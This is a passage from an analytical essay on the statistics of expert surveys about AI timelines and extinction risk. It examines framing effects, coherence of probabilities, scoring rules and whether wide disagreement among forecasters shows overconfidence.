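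The gap looks smaller when expressed as a difference in probability. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, even odds at 34 years would imply a 29% chance within 17 years. The two groups would then differ roughly as much as two people who give 50% and 29% for the same date, which is still a large difference for a change of format to produce.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap was much larger when the survey described the milestone in another way. Some respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three editions of the survey.

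An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the questions differed in other ways, and Grace and colleagues list several innocent explanations, some of which can be checked against the survey's numbers.

Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this is unlikely to explain why the two forecasts differ so much. The forecast for tasks is 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so if it rises evenly it reaches 30% in 2037. The forecast for occupations is only 10% in 2037. For disruption to explain the difference, people forecasting occupations would have to expect a two-thirds chance that a war or some other disaster derails AI before 2037, and few people can have believed that.

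The difference probably did not arise because "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" did not. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Apart from some healthcare jobs, these occupations involve little physical work. In a separate question, respondents gave even odds that AI could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years.

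Some people may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines instead of when they would be capable enough. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, but "occupation" may remind people of layoffs and regulation more than "task" does. The published answers can't rule this out, but a future survey could test it by asking each person for both a feasibility date and an adoption date.

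The order of the questions probably also led people to give later dates for full automation. They had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, so they had just pictured a hard case when they were asked about all occupations.

This may have improved their forecasts, because people can easily overlook how demanding "all" is. If each of ten kinds of work has a 93% chance of being automatable by 2047, and the ten are independent, the chance for all ten is only 48%. A third method, however, supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had moved toward human-level performance since they joined it, and extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years.

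LEAP's 2026 question about AGI also referred to occupations, but only those that are mainly non-physical. Its median answers imply that the probability of AGI reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. The comparison is loose because those experts answered three years later and saw a different definition, but it suggests that the word "occupation" doesn't always push forecasts into the next century.

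The 69-year gap is four times as large as the 17-year gap, but it is weaker evidence of unstable beliefs because people who gave the later date may have been answering a somewhat different question.

### Extinction, and the part that exceeds the whole

The three wordings of ESPAI's question about extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment differ in both cause and time limit. The first gave future AI advances as the cause, the second gave human inability to control AI, and the third gave AI advances within 100 years. In a separate question, nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

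| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A catastrophe that results from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe that results from AI, so the estimate in the second row should not exceed the one in the first. The medians exaggerate the violation because many people answer in round numbers, often 5% or 10%. When 47% of people give at least 10%, the median is 5%, and when 51% do, it is 10%. That difference of four percentage points, which could be due to chance, doubles the median.

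The means are better evidence. If the two questions had the same average answer, a gap of 3.2 points or more between the means would occur in less than 1% of surveys, given the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report. The 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction, 20.5% against 15.7%, but had far fewer respondents.

No respondent saw both questions, so nobody said that the part was likelier than the whole. But if every researcher would have rated the part no likelier than the whole, the averages of two random groups would have shown the same pattern, apart from chance. At least some researchers would therefore probably have contradicted themselves if asked both questions separately. If they had seen the questions side by side, many would presumably have noticed and changed an answer.

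The gap could also come from respondents misreading the question. Some may have taken "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" as asking them to assume that humans have lost control and then estimate the chance of extinction. They could consistently give that a higher probability than the overall risk. If people who read it this way answered 40% on average, and everyone else averaged 16.2%, about one in seven respondents misreading it would be enough to raise the mean to 19.4%.

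The time limit caused no such problem. The mean for the next 100 years is below the mean for all time, as it should be, and the medians are equal. AI Impacts argues that a median of at least 5%, the survey's best-known figure, is therefore robust to the choice of question. This is right about the median, which stayed at or above 5% under four wordings, but the means ranged from 9% to 19.4%.

The comparison with "extremely bad" outcomes is different because nearly the same people answered that question and one of the three extinction questions. Their average probability of extinction or disempowerment, across all three wordings, was about 16.6%. Their average for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 9%, even though the question gave extinction as an example of one. If every inconsistent person were off by the maximum of 100 points, about one in thirteen people would have to be inconsistent to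 produce that gap, and smaller errors would require many more.

Some of them may again have had a reason, such as believing that an AI which takes permanent control but treats people well would disempower humanity without being extremely bad. The word "severe" makes that reading somewhat strained, but we can't tell from the survey how many people had it in mind. The question about outcomes was also conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, while the extinction questions were not. This difference should have moved the answers in the opposite direction, unless people expected weaker AI to cause much of the risk.

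The raw data on milestones contain clearer evidence that individuals were inconsistent. In these data, 196 people gave answers implying that a milestone was less likely to have arrived by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and removed them. Seven of the 196 gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so they probably thought each number referred to a separate period. Removing the impossible answers makes the forecasts more sensible, but it also makes the published results understate how often people contradicted themselves.

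### Why a named cause seems more likely

Psychologists found similar contradictions long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes one among professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was higher, 0.47% against 0.14%. Mentioning an invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension, which the first group had to think of for themselves.

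Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which reflects how strongly the evidence that comes to mind favors it. When people compare a hypothesis *A* with an alternative *B*, their judged probability of *A* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

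People usually judge a broad description more likely when it is "unpacked" into named parts, because the names bring neglected possibilities to mind. In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Others who judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately gave probabilities that added up to 73%. According to the theory, people can even judge a part more likely than the whole if the part is described vividly enough.

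The narrower question may have received a higher average because "inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes a way for the catastrophe to happen, whereas people have to imagine one when asked about "future AI advances."

The same formula can explain why "extremely bad" received so little probability. In the extinction questions, the only alternative is that extinction or disempowerment doesn't happen. If extinction has a support of 1 and this alternative has a support of 5, the judged probability of extinction is 1/6, or about 17%. The question about outcomes names four alternatives to "extremely bad", including rapid human flourishing. If naming them raises their combined support to 10, the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%. These numbers were chosen to match the survey, so they show only that support theory can account for the gap.

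Support theory doesn't establish which wording produces the more accurate answer. Naming a cause may correct a person who had overlooked it, or lead them to exaggerate it because they have just read about it. Survey designers could find out more by varying the number of causes and the number of alternatives separately. If unpacking explains the change in answers, naming more ways for AI to go wrong should raise the risk estimate, and naming more ways for AI to go well should lower it.

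### What incoherence costs

A person whose credences break the rules of probability can change them to reduce their total squared error whatever happens, a result that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. For example, someone who holds both ESPAI medians gives a 10% chance to catastrophe through loss of control and a 5% chance to catastrophe from AI of any kind. Changing both to 7.5% makes the pair coherent. The table shows the sum of the squared errors on the two questions.

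| What happens | Error with 10% and 5% | Error with 7.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 0.0125 | 0.01125 |
| AI catastrophe without loss of control | 0.9125 | 0.86125 |
| AI catastrophe through loss of control | 1.7125 | 1.71125 |

The new pair does better in every row, and the same method improves any incoherent pair. Each pair of credences can be plotted as a point on a graph. The three possible outcomes are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent pairs fill that triangle. An incoherent pair lies outside it, and moving the pair to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. This lowers the squared error whichever outcome occurs, because squared error is the square of the distance to the corner that turns out to be true.

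The guaranteed gain can be tiny. In this example it is 0.00125, which matters much less than whether the true risk is nearer 0.1% or 50%. Someone who gave 90% for both would be coherent but, if no catastrophe came, far less accurate.

In practice, the coherence of a person's answers is some evidence of their accuracy. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked people for several logically related probabilities, moved each person's answers to the nearest coherent set, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less correction. The combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami made intelligence analysts' answers coherent and then averaged them. This reduced the average error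 by 61%, although some of the reduction came from the averaging.

Both studies used problems with known answers, and people who handle probabilities carefully may also know more or try harder. We don't yet know whether coherence identifies the better forecasters of AI risk. Researchers could test this with little effort on short-range questions, by asking panelists about overlapping events and comparing their coherence with their later scores.

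### From 5% to one in 15 million

The largest known framing effect on estimates of extinction comes from an experiment run alongside the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk. College graduates from the general public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

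Accounts of this experiment conflict. Some give the lower figure as 1 in 30 million, and some describe the risk as extinction from AI instead of extinction from any cause. Grace and colleagues put the difference at nearly six orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly a million. A fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million fits that description, since it is a factor of 750,000, but a fall from 5% to 1 in 30 million is too large, at 1.5 million. A fall to 1 in 30 million would fit if the starting point were 2%, the public's usual median for extinction from AI. Most likely the two figures come from different questions, with 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

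The two groups' typical estimates were too far apart for both to be close to the truth. The typical person in one group thought extinction was more likely than rolling two sixes with a pair of dice, while the typical person in the other thought it was at least 50 times less likely than death by lightning.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, and readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* debated which was responsible for the different answers. One thought the switch to odds could explain the difference by itself, because people meet odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, and because "0.1%" sounds small while "1 in 1,000" sounds large. Another suspected the examples, and proposed separating the two causes by giving some people percentages with examples of rare events and others odds with examples of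 common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

Nobody in the debate knew how much a change of format would shift experts' estimates. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be enormous. If the change lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 1,000, a median of 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods of eliciting low probabilities among five topics for further research.

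Grace doubts that ESPAI respondents who wrote 5% meant a tiny probability. In the FAQ, she argues that someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had all meant tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had presumably seen more examples of rare events, but their estimates were similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

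These are good reasons to doubt that rounding explains the 5%. They are weaker reasons to doubt anchoring, in which the format influences what a person believes and not just how they report it. Someone with no prior opinion may take a scale from 0 to 100 as a hint about which answers are reasonable. The comparison with people who have thought more about AI isn't decisive either, because worry about AI may have led them to think about it.

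The odds format also distorts answers. A percentage scale leaves little room for probabilities below 1%, whereas "1 in X" has no upper limit, so a person who merely means "extremely unlikely" has to choose among a million, a billion and a trillion with nothing to guide them. The lower estimate therefore isn't necessarily more accurate. AI Impacts makes the same point, and notes that the effect seems to have been observed only once.

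### A share of votes read as a probability

A problem with wording also arose outside experiments, in a survey of LEAP, the panel of AI experts. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would in retrospect choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as a 23% chance of that scenario.

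Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that AI will end up between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and expect 23% of the panel to call the result rapid. She would answer 23% despite having no doubt about how AI will turn out. Another expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will vote for the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that no one will. He would also answer 23% if he reported the average share he expects, but 0% if he reported the most likely share.

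The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the panel. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The numbers are the same, but readers can no longer take them directly as the experts' own probabilities. This matters for overprecision because a 23% share doesn't show whether an expert is very unsure about AI or only expects colleagues to disagree about how to describe it.

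Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists had no slower option. A co-author of the report replied that people should choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covers slower progress, and added that some people thought it had already arrived. Calling a demanding scenario "slow" might still have raised expectations, but the institute would have to give another random group a different set of scenarios to measure that effect. The co-author said that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the results will follow.

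### When is a shifting answer overprecise?

The format of a question provides no evidence about AI. If researchers would have given a date 17 years later in response to a different format, their answer contains an error that has nothing to do with computer chips or algorithms. A range should cover every source of error, including the effect of the wording, so a range that leaves this effect out is overprecise.

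This widens a narrow range more than a wide one. Suppose the best central estimate is halfway between the answers the two formats produce, so that one format lowers a person's answer by 8.5 years and the other raises it by 8.5 years. If their other errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, and they allow only for those errors, their 80% ranges will contain the correct answer about 65% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the ranges will contain it about 76% of the time.

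The second case is closer to what experts say about AGI. The LEAP experts' quartiles for its arrival, 2039 and 2065, imply a standard deviation of about 19 years on a bell curve. Ranges that wide can allow for most of a 17-year framing effect. The effect is a bigger problem for people who give narrow ranges, and ESPAI's combined curves don't show how many respondents did.

People can be too sure of their probability of extinction even when they give a single number instead of a range. Researchers could measure this by asking people how much their answer would change if the question were worded differently, and then asking the reworded question a few weeks later. Someone who expects to stay within a point or two of 5%, and then answers "1 in 100,000", was overprecise about their own credence. The same change would not show overprecision in someone who expected their answer to move by a factor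 of 1,000.

None of the surveys here did this, which leaves room for the serious objection that people can give unstable answers without being confident in them. Only about 10% of ESPAI respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the others probably made up a probability on the spot and would readily have admitted it. Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates that nobody should treat as highly reliable. If the respondents see them the same way, the framing effects show that their credences aren't resilient, but the respondents never claimed that they were.

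The most overconfident people may show the smallest framing effects. Someone who is certain that AI will destroy humanity will answer 99% however the question is worded, and someone who is certain that it won't will write 0% or "1 in a trillion". A person with a weak opinion relies more on hints in the question. People whose answers change with the wording could therefore have too little confidence as easily as too much, and researchers can't tell which without also asking how sure they are.

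Overprecision is easier to prove in people who quote the results. With 1,321 answers, the 95% interval for the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances runs from about 15.0% to 17.4%. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it accounts only for chance variation in who answered. The other three wordings produced means of 9%, 14.4% and 19.4%, all outside it. Anyone who cites 16.2%, give or take a point, as what AI researchers believe is more confident in that number than the survey justifies.

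## What does wide disagreement about extinction prove?

Everyone in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, answered the same questions in the same format, so differences in wording can't explain why their estimates of AI risk were so far apart. Hadshar reports the medians below for superforecasters and AI experts. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

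| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.9 |

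The ratio between the two groups' estimates is smaller for catastrophe than for extinction, but the difference in percentage points is larger. For extinction, the ratio also shrinks over time while the percentage-point difference grows.

Disagreement is much larger within each group than between the groups. In the tournament's raw data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts gave answers from about 0.1% to near certainty. Across both groups, seven people answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

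More recent surveys are just as far apart. Superforecasters in a 2025 survey gave a median of 0.15% by 2100, although the organizers had asked for intuitive impressions instead of careful forecasts. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Most of them work on these risks because they consider them serious, so their median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

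### Eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were experts.

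At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

The disagreement doesn't seem to have come mainly from misunderstanding. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and the institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But one reader noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

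Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

### The argument from disagreement

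People who see numbers like these often conclude that the forecasters can't all be right, so they must be overconfident. The full argument has four premises:

1. Everyone is estimating the probability of the same event.
2. The available evidence supports one correct probability for that event.
3. The estimates are so far apart that most of them can't be close to the correct one.
4. Anyone whose estimate is far from the correct probability is too sure of it.

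Grace and colleagues accept something like the third premise. They observe that when respondents give very different answers, only a limited number can be close to the truth, and they take this as a sign that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters. They don't add the fourth premise, which is needed to infer overprecision from inaccuracy.

### The error that disagreement guarantees

How much the third premise proves depends on what "far apart" means, and a scoring rule gives one way to measure it. Suppose *p* is one person's forecast, *m* is the average of everyone's forecasts, and *o* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The person's error, *p* − *o*, is the sum of *p* − *m* and *m* − *o*, so its square is

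(*p* − *o*)² = (*p* − *m*)² + 2(*p* − *m*)(*m* − *o*) + (*m* − *o*)²

If we average this over all the forecasters, the middle term disappears, because people's differences from the mean add up to zero. What remains is the identity behind the test of the LEAP experts' ranges:

average squared error = variance of the forecasts + squared error of the mean forecast

The average squared error must therefore be at least as large as the variance.

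For two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, the mean forecast is 10.06%. Each forecast is 9.94 percentage points from the mean, so the variance is 0.0994², or about 0.0099. If no catastrophe happens, their average squared error will be 0.0200, of which 0.0099 comes from their disagreement and 0.0101 from the error of their mean. If both had forecast 10.06%, their average squared error would be 0.0099 lower whether or not a catastrophe happened.

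An error of 0.0099 is small. Someone who answers 50% to every question has a squared error of 0.25. By this measure, the skeptics and the concerned group disagree about as much as two people who give 60% and 40% for rain tomorrow, whose guaranteed average error is 0.01.

The logarithmic rule gives a different impression. A forecaster's loss is −ln of the probability they gave to what happened, measured in nats. The table shows the losses for the same two people, and what each would lose if both switched to 1.7%, the probability given by averaging their log odds.

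| What happens | Loss at 20% | Loss at 0.12% | Average loss | Loss if both say 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.223 | 0.001 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
| Catastrophe | 1.609 | 6.725 | 4.167 | 4.072 |

Switching lowers the average loss by 0.095 nats in both rows. For any two probabilities *a* and *b*, this guaranteed saving is

−ln(√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)))

Whatever the true probability is, the pair's average expected loss must also exceed that of someone who knows it by at least this amount, 0.095 nats. The two people therefore typically give what actually happens a probability at least 9% lower than that person does.

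| Two forecasts | Guaranteed squared error | Guaranteed excess logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 20% and 0.12% | 0.0099 | 0.095 |
| 3% and 0.38% | 0.00017 | 0.0063 |
| 1% and 0.0001% | 0.000025 | 0.0049 |

Squared error depends only on the difference between the forecasts, so it treats 20% and 0.12% for catastrophe almost exactly like 60% and 40% for rain. The logarithmic rule is more sensitive to differences near zero, and it scores the disagreement about catastrophe as nearly five times as bad as the one about rain. A compromise forecast of about 10% would minimize the pair's average squared error, while 1.7% would minimize their average logarithmic loss.

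Neither scoring rule is right for every purpose. If a government would take a precaution at any risk above 0.2%, it would act on an estimate of 20% but not on one of 0.12%, and squared error understates the importance of that difference. If the precaution were worthwhile only above 50%, the disagreement would not affect the decision.

Under either rule, disagreements over many orders of magnitude can involve little error. An estimate of 1% is 10,000 times as high as one of 0.0001%, but the guaranteed loss is tiny. If the true risk is 0.0001%, the person who said 1% has lost only about 0.01 nats. The 100-billion-fold range among superforecasters is therefore weaker evidence of bad forecasting than the gap between 20% and 0.12%, at least where the range comes from differences between very small probabilities.

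### Errors that calibrated people expect

These guaranteed losses show that at least one person is inaccurate, but not that anyone is overprecise, because calibrated people expect to make errors too. When a calibrated person gives events a 20% chance, their average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. When they give events a 0.12% chance, it is about 0.0012. The average of the two is about 0.081, about eight times the error that comes from this pair's disagreement.

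The LEAP experts' ranges were right at the limit of a similar test, but the answers about extinction are well within it. Grace and colleagues report that the answers behind ESPAI's mean of 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which gives a variance of about 0.053. If the researchers were calibrated, their average squared error would be 0.162 × 0.838 − 0.053, or about 0.083. This is larger than the variance, so the researchers could disagree this much and still be calibrated.

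This test is easy to pass with single probabilities, because so much of the expected error comes from not knowing whether the event will happen. If one person says 0%, the pair fails only if the other says more than 67%. Passing is therefore weak evidence that people are calibrated, but it does refute the claim that answers this scattered must be overconfident.

### How far apart can calibrated people be?

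People with different private information can reasonably give very different probabilities, just as they can reasonably give very different ranges. Suppose Eva and Finn both start with a 2% probability of an AI catastrophe. Eva then learns of safety test results that are 12.25 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Finn studies how hard it would be to kill everyone and finds evidence that is 17 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Eva multiplies the original odds of 2 to 98 by 12.25 and ends up at 20%, while Finn divides them by 17 and ends up at 0.12%.

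Two people who start with the same probability for an event and then receive different information can't always end up with very different estimates. Each person's estimates must average out to the starting probability, *p*, so if *p* is small, neither person can often give a high estimate. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that the average gap between the two is at most 2*p*(1 − *p*).

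With a starting probability of 2%, the average gap can't exceed 3.9 percentage points, so a gap as large as the one between 20% and 0.12% can occur at most about 20% of the time. If such gaps were more frequent, the average would exceed 3.9 points. With a starting probability of 5%, the limit rises to about 48%, and for starting probabilities above about 11%, this argument gives no limit.

*Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) gives an exact limit on the chance of more extreme disagreements, whatever the starting probability. If δ is less than one half, the chance that the two estimates differ by 1 − δ or more is at most 2δ/(1 + δ). The chance of a gap of at least 90 percentage points (δ = 0.1) is therefore at most about 18%.

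Calibration doesn't limit how often two people can differ by 50 points or less. If one person knows nothing about a series of coin tosses and the other knows every result, the first always says 50% and the second always says 0% or 100%. They are always 50 points apart, and both are perfectly calibrated. So Burdzy and Pal's result limits how often one calibrated expert can consider extinction nearly certain while another almost rules it out, but it doesn't apply to the gap between 20% and 0.12%.

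These limits are also hard to apply to the adversarial collaboration, because the institute recruited people who disagreed strongly. If one pair in five can differ this much without either person being mistaken, an organizer who looks for such pairs will find them.

The direction of the disagreement is more informative. Calibrated people who start with the same views must give the same probability on average, so one can't be more worried than another on every topic. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Different information could explain this if people tend to become specialists in a threat after learning something alarming about it. Otherwise, the two groups probably started with different views about how dangerous the world is.

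### Disagreement that survives discussion

Having different information justifies disagreement less once people have told each other what they think. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their current credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before receiving their separate evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the two credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

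If Finn knows that Eva moved from 2% to 20%, he can work out that her evidence favors catastrophe by a factor of 12.25, even if he never sees it. Eva can likewise work out that Finn's evidence points the other way by a factor of 17. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, both people should multiply their original odds by 12.25/17. They will then agree on about 1.4%, which is below the 2% they started from.

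In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines that Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and that Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If both are perfect reasoners with the same prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average. His new estimate will reflect her evidence as well as his own, and her best prediction of a better-informed estimate is her current one. In real conversations, most people in Alice's place would expect Bob to move only a little, perhaps to 10% or 15%.

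Lack of time is not a good excuse for disagreement either. Aaronson proved that two such people can probably get within a small distance ε of each other by exchanging messages, and that the number of bits they need grows no faster than 1/ε². Halving the remaining gap should therefore take at most about four times as much communication, however much each person knows. But his method for people with limited computing power is far too slow to use, so the difficulty of the reasoning may be a better excuse.

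The result also does not depend on perfect common knowledge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a version of the result for a weaker form of common knowledge, in which two people may know only that each other's credences lie within certain ranges. They can still disagree, but only by an amount that depends on the widths of the ranges and on how much common knowledge is weakened.

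The participants in the adversarial collaboration could learn one another's estimates, but the medians remained almost 20 percentage points apart. The XPT's participants talked for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, who update their beliefs methodically on the evidence. They find it less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, as the risk of an embarrassing result fell.

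They support this explanation with the finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That finding is also consistent with a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable. Someone who believed this would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 even without any wish to avoid embarrassment.

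The usual objection to applying Aumann's theorem is that people don't share a prior. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. If these are different priors, the theorem doesn't apply, and the groups could still disagree after any amount of discussion.

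Aaronson doubts this answer is satisfying. If people's priors differ because they had different careers, friends or teachers, they can treat those influences as evidence and ask what they would have believed without them. Someone who knows they would have held the opposite view with different genes or a different upbringing has some reason to be less sure of their own view.

Concerned participants and skeptics could each say that the other group's starting point is worse, but they would need a reason that the other group couldn't equally well give. A better forecasting record would be one, but accuracy on the XPT's short-range questions had no clear relation to people's views on extinction. Without such a reason, people who stay at 20% or 0.12% after hearing the other side are probably giving their own starting assumptions too much weight. This is the strongest argument from disagreement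 to overprecision, but it doesn't show which side is overprecise.

### Do other excuses hold up?

People who read "extinction" differently can give different answers without disagreeing. This probably explains part of the gap between surveys. Respondents at the 2026 summit estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Surveys also define advanced AI in different ways. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The summit's definition required AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

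The excuse is weaker for the XPT, which counted only outcomes in which fewer than 5,000 people survived. Some participants may have overlooked the rule, but they had months to read it and to discuss their reasoning with teammates.

People's different theories about what AI will do, and how quickly, better explain the disagreement. In a survey after the XPT, participants estimated the chance of human extinction assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports, starting with the same people's original answers about extinction from AI.

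| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Even when both groups assume that AGI will come soon, the experts' median is still six times as high, so the groups disagree about more than when AGI will arrive. The ratio falls to about two when the deadline moves to 2200, which suggests that they disagree partly about how long AGI would take to cause extinction. But the gap only shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4. The follow-up survey also didn't define extinction, so the comparison with the original answers is rough.

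The adversarial collaboration produced a similar result over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years. The groups seem to nearly agree, but the skeptics' forecast also raises a question about their confidence. If their 30% were spread over the 1,000 years at a constant annual rate, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then.

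The broader list of harms could explain much of that difference, since a large fall in well-being is probably more likely than extinction. The rest would have to come from a belief that this century is much safer than later ones. The concerned group must believe just as strongly that much of the danger falls before 2100. Both groups could therefore be overprecise about timing even if their estimates of the eventual risk are reasonable.

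The seven answers of exactly 0% in the XPT could reflect extreme overprecision or ordinary rounding. No evidence could raise a literal credence of zero, and the logarithmic loss would be infinite if the event happened. But a person may also write 0% because a form seems to call for a whole number, or because they see no practical difference between zero and one in a billion. The organizers could distinguish between these explanations by asking those people what odds they would accept.

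Zeros and near-zeros also strongly affect some summaries of the estimates and barely affect others. If one person changes an answer from one in a million to one in a trillion, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest can grow a millionfold while the median stays the same. Reports that experts disagree by "eleven orders of magnitude" may therefore depend on how small a number one or two people chose.

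Finally, some people disagree because they have hardly thought about the question. This is plausible for many ESPAI respondents, few of whom had thought about it a great deal. It can't explain why people were still so far apart after a median of 80 or 31 hours of work. But the organizers had chosen them for their strong disagreement, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people. A similar project with randomly chosen people would better test how much discussion can achieve.

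### What people believe about one another's views

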